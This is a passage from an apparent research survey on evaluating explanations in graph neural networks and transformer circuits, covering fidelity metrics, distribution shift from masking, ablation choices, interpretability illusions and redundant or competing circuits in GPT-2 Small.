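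Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting the intervention, the output measure, the class and the unit removed. For a transformer, describing the intervention includes stating where the replacement values come from and whether attention weights and normalisation are recomputed. When the research question doesn't determine which option to use, they recommend testing both. Circuit researchers could do this for normalisation by searching for a circuit and testing it with the scale frozen, then repeating both steps with the scale recomputed. A transformer without normalisation would serve as the control, as GIN did, because both procedures should give exactly the same result there.

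## Masked inputs the model never met in training

Even if a removal test leaves the remaining edges at their original strength, the model may fail because the remaining graph is unlike anything in its training data. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) cut toxic molecules from the MUTAG dataset down to their explanation subgraphs. These were valid toxic fragments, but the trained GNN classed them as non-toxic. A nitro group, one such fragment, has only two edges, far fewer than a typical molecule.

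This is a problem for Fid−, which runs the GNN on the explanation alone. In the earlier example, the nitro group alone kept the probability of "mutagenic" at 0.84. If the GNN instead gave the isolated group a probability of 0.20, Fid− would be $0.90 - 0.20 = 0.70$, and a correct explanation would look insufficient. A reader couldn't tell from the score whether the probability fell because the missing bonds carried information or because the GNN hadn't been trained on such small graphs.

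### Evidence of the shift in GNNs

Amara and colleagues projected the GNN's internal states for whole graphs onto two dimensions. The explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to the non-toxic molecules. Such projections distort distances, so they show that a shift exists but not how large it is.

Their second test used a synthetic dataset in which a graph's class depends on whether it contains a grid or a house-shaped pattern. They removed the edges outside these patterns first, and accuracy fell even though those edges should not matter. When they trained the GNN further on the thinned graphs, accuracy stayed level, so those graphs still contained enough information to classify them. The same happened on MUTAG.

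Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) provide less direct evidence in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. They deleted some of the correct edges from known explanations and added unrelated ones, so explanations with more edits should score worse. They checked this with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). Fid+ should have a correlation of −1 with the number of edits, and Fid− a correlation of 1. The table also includes their own versions of the scores, which remove only a random fraction of the edges.

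| GNN and dataset | Fid+ | Fid+, random fraction | Fid− | Fid−, random fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |

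For GCN, the ordinary scores rank explanations poorly on three of the four datasets. If this were because the GNN relied on something other than the known explanation, the random-fraction scores should have failed too. The problem also depends on the model, since the ordinary scores work well for GIN on MUTAG. On Tree-Grid, every score ranks GIN's explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly there because it was designed to classify graphs, not nodes.

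### Retraining on the masked graphs

Amara and colleagues use fine-tuning to evaluate explainers. They remove the 10% of edges that an explainer ranks highest from every training and test graph, fine-tune the GNN on the new training graphs, and measure its test accuracy. They then repeat this for larger shares of edges. The GInX score is one minus the test accuracy, so a high score means the explainer found edges the GNN needed for accurate predictions.

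Five explainers, including PGExplainer and integrated gradients, did worse than a random choice of edges. But random edges also scored about as well as the known explanations on every dataset except Benzene, so the score is weak grounds for dismissing an explainer.

A more basic objection is that the retrained GNN is a different model from the one being explained. Suppose that either bond A or bond B is enough to predict a molecule's class, and the original GNN uses only A. Removing A reduces the original to guessing. The retrained GNN learns to use B instead, so its accuracy doesn't change and A appears unimportant. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that when edges are correlated, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed. Their score therefore measures what a GNN can learn from the remaining edges, which may differ from what the original GNN used.

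Retraining can also teach the GNN to infer the class from which edges are missing, because the explainer chooses which edges to delete, as with a label-encoding explanation.

### Removing only a random fraction

Zheng and colleagues leave the GNN unchanged and keep the test graphs close to the originals. Let $R_\alpha(A)$ be a random subset of the edges in $A$ that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$. Their scores are

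$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}_{\alpha_1} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(G \setminus R_{\alpha_1}(S))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-}_{\alpha_2} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(S \cup R_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))\big]$$

Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary scores. The experiments use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so one test removes about a tenth of the explanation and the other removes about a tenth of the rest of the graph.

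For example, a molecule might have 20 bonds, two of which form the nitro group. The GNN gives the whole molecule a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.50 if one nitro bond is missing and 0.25 if both are. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, exactly one is missing in 18% of draws and both in 1%, so the necessity score is $0.18 \times 0.40 + 0.01 \times 0.65 = 0.079$, compared with 0 for an explanation made of two irrelevant bonds.

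The sufficiency test keeps the nitro group and about 16 of the other 18 bonds. The result still resembles a molecule, so the probability stays near 0.90 and the score stays near 0. If the explanation is instead two irrelevant bonds, the nitro bonds are among the 18 that can be removed, and the score is 0.079. The correct explanation therefore does better on both tests, even though the GNN would misclassify the nitro group on its own.

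These differences are small and come from few samples. Zheng and colleagues draw 50, and in this example about 40 of them would leave both nitro bonds in place. The method also assumes that the GNN is reliable on graphs close to the original. In their theory, the GNN agrees with the best possible classifier with probability $(1/(d+1))^{\delta}$, where $d$ is the number of edges by which a graph differs from the nearest typical one. With $\delta = 0.5$, agreement is 71% one edge away and 33% eight edges away. This formula is an assumption, not a measurement, and a fragile GNN might fail after a single deletion.

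### Fine-tuning once on random masks

To make the model less fragile, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune one copy of it, called a surrogate, on inputs with up to a share $\beta$ of their elements randomly removed. The evaluation then never removes more than this share. For an image of 1,000 patches and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 100 patches, so a test meant to remove half of the 800 patches outside an explanation removes 100 patches instead of 400.

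The masks used in fine-tuning are random, so they can't leak an explainer's answer, and the same surrogate can be used for every explainer. Zheng and colleagues tested the method on images, time series and text by adding increasing amounts of noise to an explanation, so they knew the correct ranking. For one image explainer, the correlation between the necessity score and this ranking should have been −1. It was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.99 for retraining, 0.20 for random fractions and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. Retraining ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards. On a set of short texts labelled by sentiment, ordinary fidelity already ranked the explanations perfectly.

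The surrogate is still a different model. Training on random masks encourages a model to spread its reliance over many parts of the input, so the surrogate might work without a part that the original needed.

### Filling the gap with familiar material

Some methods instead make the masked graph look more natural. D4Explainer, from 2023, generates realistic explanation graphs with a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into samples that resemble the training data. ProxyExplainer, from 2024, generates a realistic stand-in for the explanation subgraph. Both leave the GNN unchanged, but the parts they generate can also affect the prediction. If a generator adds another toxic fragment to a nitro group, a prediction of "toxic" is weak evidence that the nitro group matters.

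*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with older explainers. On a mutagenicity dataset, their AUROCs for finding the known edges were 65.4 and 66.4 out of 100. GNNExplainer scored 66.8 and PGExplainer 85.6, so more natural graphs did not by themselves lead to better explanations.

Luo and colleagues trace part of the shift to masking itself. Multiplying a message by a mask value of 0.36 reduces a length of 5 to 1.8, and later layers receive weaker signals than they did in training. Even with the correct explanation as the mask, messages in GCN and GIN were smaller than normal at the first layer, and the gap persisted or grew at later ones. NICE mixes each message with noise of the same length instead:

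$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon, \qquad \|\epsilon\| = \|m\|$$

Here $\rho$ is the mask value and $\epsilon$ points in a random direction. For $\rho = 0.36$ and a message of length 5, the average squared length of the masked message is $0.36 \times 25 + 0.64 \times 25 = 25$, the same as before masking.

An experiment comparing noise with masking kept either the correct edges or the same number of random ones. The figures show how much each treatment weakened the original prediction in two tasks about rings in molecules.

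| Task | Treatment of the other edges | Correct edges kept | Random edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rings | Masking | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Counting rings | Noise | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Largest ring | Masking | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Largest ring | Noise | 0.14 | 0.13 |

With noise, random edges preserve the prediction about as well as the correct ones, so this comparison can't show which explanation is better, although Luo and colleagues take the lower figures for noise as an advantage. The noise may leave too much intact, because a message of normal length still shows that an edge exists, which could be enough to detect a ring. Its random direction may also be unlike that of any natural message. NICE had a higher AUROC than its competitors for finding the known edges on all eight datasets, but it also penalises unstable predictions and integrates gradients, so the noise may not be the reason.

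### Scoring explanations by generalisation

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) score explanations without masking inputs. They train a new GNN with a penalty for sensitivity to nodes outside the explanation, then test it on graphs that differ from the training data, for example in molecular weight. The score is the percentage change in accuracy relative to a GNN trained without the penalty. If accuracy rose from 70% to 73.5%, the score would be 5.

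The evaluation involved training 11,200 models. With known explanations and one GNN design, the tabulated scores were all positive, from 0.01 to 10.58. But each is the highest result from three test sets, which makes a positive score more likely even if the explanation doesn't help. With GIN, known explanations sometimes reduced accuracy. Many explainers scored exactly zero on a dataset of triangles, because the procedure for extracting a common pattern often produced a three-node path. This path occurs throughout the graphs, so the procedure marked every node as important and left nothing to penalise.

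A post-hoc explainer should identify what the model relies on, but this score measures whether an explanation identifies what actually determines the label. Suppose a GNN predicts toxicity from an irrelevant atom that happens to be common in toxic training molecules. An explainer that correctly identifies this atom would get a poor score, since a GNN trained to rely on it would generalise badly. An explainer that picked out the atoms that cause toxicity would score well, even though the model doesn't use them.

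### Ordinary prompts, unfamiliar internal states

A circuit test gives the transformer an ordinary prompt but may still put it in an internal state that never occurred in training. The final output of GPT-2 Small, for example, has 157 incoming edges. If a circuit keeps ten of them, the output receives the sum of ten clean messages and 147 corrupted ones. In the IOI task, the clean messages come from a prompt in which John appears twice and the corrupted ones from a prompt about Gary, Nora and Naomi, a combination that no single prompt produces.

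*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason to expect such states. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 5 centred on the origin. The points (5, 0) and (0, 5) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (5, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is outside the disc, 7.1 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that some combinations fall outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

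An unfamiliar state can make a bad explanation look good, or a good one look bad. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units, in which a positive total means class A. They took an input from class B and added the average difference between the classes. The network then classified it as A, as intended, but only because of a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. A circuit could likewise pass a faithfulness test by activating something that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

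Some unfamiliar states are harmless. For example, a change has no effect on the next layer's output if that layer's weights multiply it to zero. Other changes preserve the answer on the tested prompts but alter it on others, so a few successful tests don't show that a change is harmless.

### Mean, resample and optimal ablation

Neither mean ablation nor resample ablation guarantees a state the model would reach on a real prompt. If a head outputs 5 for half the prompts and −5 for the other half, its mean is 0, a value it never produces. Resampling gives each head a value it does produce, but that value may conflict with the outputs of the kept components.

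Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish the loss of information, which they call deletion, from the harm done by misleading replacement values, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace component $A$ with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M_A(x, a)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ when $A$ has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the full model's output $M(x)$. A random replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt can't do better than $a^{*}$ on average, because its expected loss is an average of the expected losses of constants, and no constant has a lower expected loss than $a^{*}$. GraphMask's learned baseline uses much the same idea.

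The next table gives their results for IOI on GPT-2 Small. The middle column shows the damage from the optimal constant as a share of the damage from each other replacement, for the median head or MLP block. The last column shows how much lower the loss was for a 1,000-edge circuit found and tested with optimal constants than for one found and tested with the other replacement.

| Replacement value | Damage from the optimal constant, as a share | Reduction in circuit loss |
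|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | Not tested |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 62% |
| Activation from a random IOI prompt | 17.7% | 88% |
| Activation from the matching corrupted prompt | 88.9% | 32% |

Replacing a single component's activation with one from a matching corrupted prompt does little more damage than replacing it with the optimal constant, while using a random IOI prompt does over five times as much. Both are forms of resample ablation, so the damage from that method depends heavily on the choice of prompt. A matching prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the kept and replaced activations conflict less. The optimal constants have a larger advantage across a whole circuit.

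An optimal constant can repair the model, which may explain part of the extra damage from zeros, means and random prompts that Li and Janson attribute entirely to spoofing. If a removed head always adds 3 to the score for names, the constant can add the same 3, and the head will seem unnecessary. Training starts from the mean and minimises only the loss, so the constant may also drift to a value that no prompt produces. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't encode the answer to an individual one, but low damage doesn't prove that the resulting state is natural.

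They also compare the circuits researchers found by hand with the best ones found by search. With optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size has a loss 29% below the manual circuit's. With the other replacement methods, smaller circuits have losses 84% to 85% below the manual circuit's. This favours optimal ablation if the manual circuit is nearly right, which is not certain.

### Patching a single direction

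Some researchers replace an activation along only one direction to find where a model stores a feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can produce an illusion. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one that differs between prompts but has no effect on the output, and another that would change the output but is always 0.

Prompt A gives (3, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). Replacing the whole activation for B with the one for A changes only the first coordinate, so the output stays the same. Now patch only along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ in this direction, and adding that much of $v$ to B's activation gives

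$$(-1, 0) + \tfrac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) = (1, 2)$$

The second coordinate is now 2, and the output changes as if the diagonal stored the feature. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction for the IOI task in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They also found the effect in factual recall and argue that it is likely wherever one component passes a feature to another and an MLP layer sits between them.

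Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply weakens the case that the problem is common, but the arithmetic above still shows that a successful patch is not enough evidence. In the example, comparing the patched value of 2 with natural values would reveal the problem.

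Most circuit methods replace whole messages, so they avoid this form of the illusion. A related illusion can arise when a test replaces only one of two heads whose outputs normally cancel each other.

### How far patched activations lie from normal ones

Grant and colleagues measured the shift directly for three kinds of intervention in language models. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations. Another replaces activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes them with a small number of features. The third, distributed alignment search, learns which directions to swap. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. None of the three is edge ablation, so these results don't show how far a typical circuit test shifts a model's activations.

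Adding a penalty for leaving the natural range reduced the shift in the third method. With a small penalty, the patches changed a seven-billion-parameter model's behaviour as reliably as they did without it. In a synthetic task, patches with a larger shift tended to work less well on new classes, which suggests that the size of the shift can warn of a real problem.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, automatically checks for abnormal patched activations. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's normal activations and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in standard deviations, exceeds a default of 2. This threshold seems too low for long vectors. A natural activation with 768 Gaussian dimensions typically has a distance of about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$, so the check would flag nearly everything.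 A threshold based on the distances of natural activations would work better. The library also labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is large, but a patch that correctly changes an important feature would have a large effect too.

### Which remedies suit circuits

Retraining on masked inputs does not suit circuit analysis, because a circuit is a claim about particular weights. Fine-tuning a transformer to tolerate ablation could move the computation to other heads. F-Fidelity's surrogate has the same drawback, though its random masks wouldn't bias the test towards one circuit over another. The generalisation score would also require a new transformer. Testing a circuit on different kinds of prompts, as Rai and colleagues did, leaves the original model unchanged.

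Replacing random fractions of edges is easier to transfer to transformers, since it doesn't change the weights. For a 1,000-edge circuit in GPT-2 Small, the necessity test would replace about 100 circuit edges at a time. The sufficiency test would replace about 3,150 of the other 31,491, which may still be enough to create an unfamiliar state, so smaller fractions would be worth trying. The sufficiency test would also support a weaker claim, because a circuit is supposed to work with everything else ablated, and a test that leaves 90% of the other edges intact can't establish that. It also differs from the Extension Sufficiency Test, which searches for the most damaging selection of edges instead of averaging over random selections.

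None of the circuit studies described here fine-tunes the model on random ablations or scores a finished circuit by ablating random fractions of edges. Li and Janson come closest with a search method called Uniform Gradient Sampling, which sets each edge's mask to 0, 1 or a random value in between and learns from many such mixtures while the transformer stays fixed. On IOI, it found a 385-edge circuit with a KL divergence of 0.220, using 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit of similar faithfulness. However, they score the final circuit by ablating every edge outside it.

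In circuit analysis, matching corrupted prompts already supply realistic replacements that fit what remains, as generated graphs are meant to do for GNNs. These prompts are harder to write for behaviours less regular than indirect object identification (IOI).

NICE's square-root weights could improve IBCircuit's search. At $\lambda = 0.5$, IBCircuit adds half of a head's output to half of an independent noise value with the same variance, which leaves $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ of the normal variance. Weighting their deviations from the mean by $\sqrt{\lambda}$ and $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ instead would preserve the full variance. The change would affect the search but not the final test.

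In any of these tests, a researcher could record the inputs to each circuit component during ablation and measure their distance from inputs on ordinary prompts, using the distance between two ordinary sets as the baseline. If a circuit scores poorly and its inputs are far outside the normal range, the low score is weak evidence against it. If its inputs are within the range, the low score is more likely due to lost information.

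## Redundant pathways and competing explanations

Even a removal test that keeps the model in a normal state may not identify a single explanation, because a model can compute the same thing in more than one place. Suppose a network's input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is their logical OR, which is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals the input. The four candidate circuits contain both nodes, only A, only B, or neither. In the table, ablation sets a node to 0.

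| Circuit | Sufficient: gives the right output alone | Necessary: removing it destroys the output | Minimal: sufficient, with no sufficient part smaller than itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | No | No | No |
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | No |

A alone and B alone tie as the smallest sufficient circuit. Each has a perfect faithfulness of 1 on the normalised scale but the worst completeness, 1 instead of 0, because when one node is removed, the other is still enough to produce the output. If the circuit must also be necessary, only the pair qualifies. But the pair is not minimal, and a reader can't tell from a list of both nodes whether the output needs both or just one.

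### Sufficiency and necessity in GNNs

GNN explainers differ in which of the two properties they look for. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference with a mutagenic molecule that contains nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitro group attached. A search for a sufficient subgraph returns the nitrobenzene plus some bonds from other rings. A search for bonds whose removal changes the prediction returns only three bonds, which are enough to break the structure but not to identify it. The paper's method, CF², looks for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction on its own and changes it when removed. In the OR network, CF² would select both nodes.

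Scores for these properties also depend on what the test changes. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some GNNs and graphs, choosing different changes can move a score across its whole range. In one of the paper's comparisons, explanations from the GNN LECI were more sufficient than GSAT's (81 against 78 out of 100) when the test could replace the rest of the graph with part of another graph, but less sufficient (82 against 84) when it only deleted edges. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the comparison.

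Another of their results applies directly to circuits. Fid+ removes the whole explanation, so its value is the same whether the explanation contains only two relevant edges or those two and 50 irrelevant ones. Removing a random fraction doesn't help, because each relevant edge has the same chance of removal however many irrelevant edges the explanation contains. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges, so irrelevant edges make the test less likely to remove relevant ones. Deleting two edges from an explanation with only two relevant edges removes both. If the explanation also contains eight irrelevant edges, only 38% of draws remove at least one relevant edge.

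GSAT explanations that kept the top 30% of edges got a random-fraction score of 18 and a new score of 54. Those that kept the top 90% got 21 and 34. The completeness score for circuits also ablates the whole circuit at once, so it too cannot detect irrelevant edges.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues also show that perfect faithfulness can be useless. In an injective GNN, different inputs always lead to different internal states, so any change outside the explanation affects the output at least slightly. In graph classification, only the whole graph is a perfectly sufficient and necessary explanation. Transformers probably have a similar problem, since replacing almost any message will shift the logits a little. A useful circuit can therefore be faithful only within some tolerance, and more than one circuit can fall within it.

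### The smallest subgraph that keeps the prediction

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) define a "trivial explanation" as the smallest subgraph that receives the original label when the GNN processes it alone. They prove that the training objectives of GSAT, GMT and similar methods favour exactly these explanations, assuming the GNN is perfectly accurate and either includes or excludes each edge.

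A trivial explanation can leave out part of the classifier's rule. Suppose one classifier accepts any graph with an edge, and another accepts only graphs in which every node has an edge. In any graph that both accept, any single edge is a trivial explanation for either classifier, so no number of these explanations could show which classifier produced them. A prime implicant can distinguish the two because it has to guarantee the prediction whatever else is present. In a triangle, it is one edge for the first classifier and two edges for the second, because two edges are needed to reach all three nodes.

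If a classifier checks whether a graph has any edge, and the graph has several, a trivial explanation also has zero necessity because removing one edge leaves others. This is the same situation as in the OR network, with edges in place of nodes. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that an explanation has non-zero necessity only if it overlaps with every prime implicant. The prime implicants of the OR network are A alone and B alone, so a necessary circuit must include both. Trivial explanations work better when the label depends only on whether a pattern such as a nitro group is present, because they are then also prime implicants.

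A minimal circuit also doesn't show whether the model has a backup for a node. A transformer with only node A could yield the same circuit as one with a second node that does the same job, although disabling A would break the first model and have no effect on the second.

### Explaining an explanation

A stable explanation can also leave out an alternative. When a self-explainable GNN's explanation is fed back to it as input, its edge scores can change because the mask alters the messages, and so the node states used to compute the scores. Tai, Liu and colleagues propose that the GNN gives some edges a lasting signal that they are important or unimportant, while the scores of other edges depend mainly on their surroundings. In their tests on SMGNN, changes in an unimportant edge's score were moderately correlated with changes in the scores of neighbouring edges. The scores of important edges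 stayed largely stable until the size penalty became strong.

They use this to lower the scores of unstable edges. If $m$ is an edge's original score and $\Delta s$ is the change on the second pass, the new score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\,(1-\eta\,\Delta s)\,m\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge whose score fell from 0.9 to 0.4 now gets 0.45, while one that stayed at 0.8 keeps its score and moves ahead. The correction needs only one extra run of the model and improved explanations across the datasets they tried.

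In the OR network, though, a selector that picks A will pick A again after B is removed, so the explanation is stable but omits B. Rerunning a circuit search within the circuit it already found would miss B for the same reason.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Whether a circuit search finds both redundant nodes depends on the direction of the ablation. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The table shows what happens to a two-input gate whose inputs are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one. The interaction is again the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects.

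| Gate | Corrupt one input in a clean run | Corrupt both inputs | Interaction | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| ADDER | −1 | −2 | 0 | +1 |

Most circuit methods corrupt a clean run, which reveals every input of an AND or ADDER gate but not of an OR gate. ACDC removes whichever OR input it tries first and then keeps the other. Edge Pruning also tends to keep one, and which one depends on the masks' starting values. EAP can miss both, because a small change to either input doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero. Restoring clean values in a corrupted run finds all the OR inputs but may miss some AND inputs. The difference between AND and OR gates also explains the nitrobenzene example, in which breaking a few bonds was enough because the structure needs all its bonds.

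Chen, Yang and colleagues run the search in both directions. They assign edges found only by corruption to AND gates, those found only by restoration to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. In GPT-2 Small on IOI, removing one OR edge had little effect, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one, as expected. Most OR gates combined edges from heads with the same role in Wang and colleagues' circuit, whereas AND gates combined different roles. The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the corruption search keeps many more edges than the restoration search, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges. To avoid this, they make the circuits about equal in size, a working assumption.

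Searching in both directions also made the results of repeated searches more consistent. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, two ordinary Edge Pruning runs differed on about 90 more edges than two runs of the combined version. The corresponding figures were about 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones, so a faithfulness score would not have shown that the ordinary circuits were missing alternatives.

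### What remains after removing a circuit

If a circuit omits redundant pathways, the model may still perform the task when the circuit is removed. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happens with existing methods and proposes DiscoGP as a remedy. DiscoGP learns masks under zero ablation and adds a loss that pushes the rest of the model towards guessing. In the OR network, this loss would make the search keep both nodes.

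The table gives accuracy on three tasks in GPT-2 Small, using the version of DiscoGP that removes only edges.

| Task | ACDC circuit | Model without ACDC circuit | DiscoGP circuit | Model without DiscoGP circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 85.2% | 54.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| IOI | 51.6% | 50.6% | 100% | 57.5% |
| Factual questions | 0.1% | 5.0% | 96.6% | 0.3% |

These results only weakly support the claim that the model still performs adequately. IOI is a choice between two names, so 50.6% is close to chance, and the model did slightly better without DiscoGP's circuit than without ACDC's. The agreement examples come from pairs of sentences, so if the score is also a choice between two words, 54.6% is not far above chance. Wang and colleagues' backup name movers take over after the main ones are ablated, which is better evidence that a transformer can lose part of a circuit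 and still do the task.

### Counting every explanation

In a very small network, researchers can count how many explanations fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that gave the correct output for every input. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500.

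They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the matching neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm, so even the strict test of intervening on internal states did not determine which algorithm the network used.

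As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, though the reduction levelled off after four gates.

Finding 85 circuits is less surprising than it looks, because XOR has only four input combinations and the circuits did not have to pass a necessity test. Language tasks offer many more prompts for ruling out wrong circuits, but language models also contain far more possible circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two reasons for such ties. In underspecification, the data fit several explanations, and the paper recommends restricting which explanations are allowed. In overdetermination, several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour, and it recommends more targeted interventions.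 The OR network is overdetermined, so no amount of extra input data could break the tie between A and B.

### Nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2 Small

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in language models by running DiscoGP repeatedly with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. On IOI, they found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that each scored 100% with everything else set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union, while two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0% and had accuracies of at least 91%.

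Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a task need not have a unique mechanism, but the edges shared by the two circuits may be important even though they are few. Removing the smaller circuit from the model removes only 96 edges from the larger one, yet accuracy falls to 46%. Either the larger circuit needs those 96 edges, or edges outside it that remain in the model interfere with it.

Their 20-circuit experiment supports the first possibility. Eleven edges appeared in all 20 IOI circuits, whereas 20 random circuits of the same size would almost certainly have none in common. These 11 edges alone scored over 90%, and a subset of three scored 86.7%. When the researchers excluded those three edges, they could no longer find an accurate circuit for the full IOI task. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

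Splitting IOI by the order of the names did yield accurate circuits without the three edges. But the split makes the task easier, because the answer is always the first name in one group of prompts and always the second in the other. A circuit could therefore succeed by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name is repeated.

The three-edge circuit may itself be a shortcut, created by masking, that the full model does not normally use. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of one attention head, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. In the isolated circuit, the head's queries and keys receive no input, so it should attend equally to every earlier token. It would then lower the repeated name's score twice and the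 other name's score once, which favours the right answer. In the full model, the head's attention depends on the input.

The amount of overlap also depends on the search objective. For Edge Pruning on IOI, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the objective only required circuits to choose the right name, and by 34.0% when it required them to match the model's full output distribution. This agrees with Méloux and colleagues' finding that a network trained on more tasks has fewer valid explanations. Changing the order in which ACDC visited the heads of each layer also changed the circuit, but about half of an average circuit appeared in every run.

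Chen, Jin and colleagues also expect many circuits on theoretical grounds, because different sets of edges can add up to nearly the same output. Suppose 20 edges each add 1 to the right name's lead, and a lead of 10 is enough. Any 10 of them form a minimal circuit, so there are 184,756 minimal circuits, and some pairs have no edge in common. The full model uses all 20 edges in one sum, so circuits with no edge in common can still be parts of a single mechanism.

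The paper argues that its circuits, unlike backup heads, are already active when the model runs normally. The accuracy tests cannot establish this because they set everything outside each circuit to zero, and that kind of intervention activates backup heads.

### Different edges, the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion, although Jingcheng Niu worked on both papers. In their main task, copying, the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D" and later "A B C", and should predict "D". They drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. They ran three ACDC searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

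The circuits had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But edges that appeared in only one band's circuits also helped on the other bands. The edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no sign of different computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ in structure but do the same thing.

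To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory, depending on a cue. Ablations had already shown that the rules used different components, and the circuit tests detected this too. In the main experiment, however, they could reliably detect an advantage on a circuit's own band only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They did not look for differences between token positions or within components.

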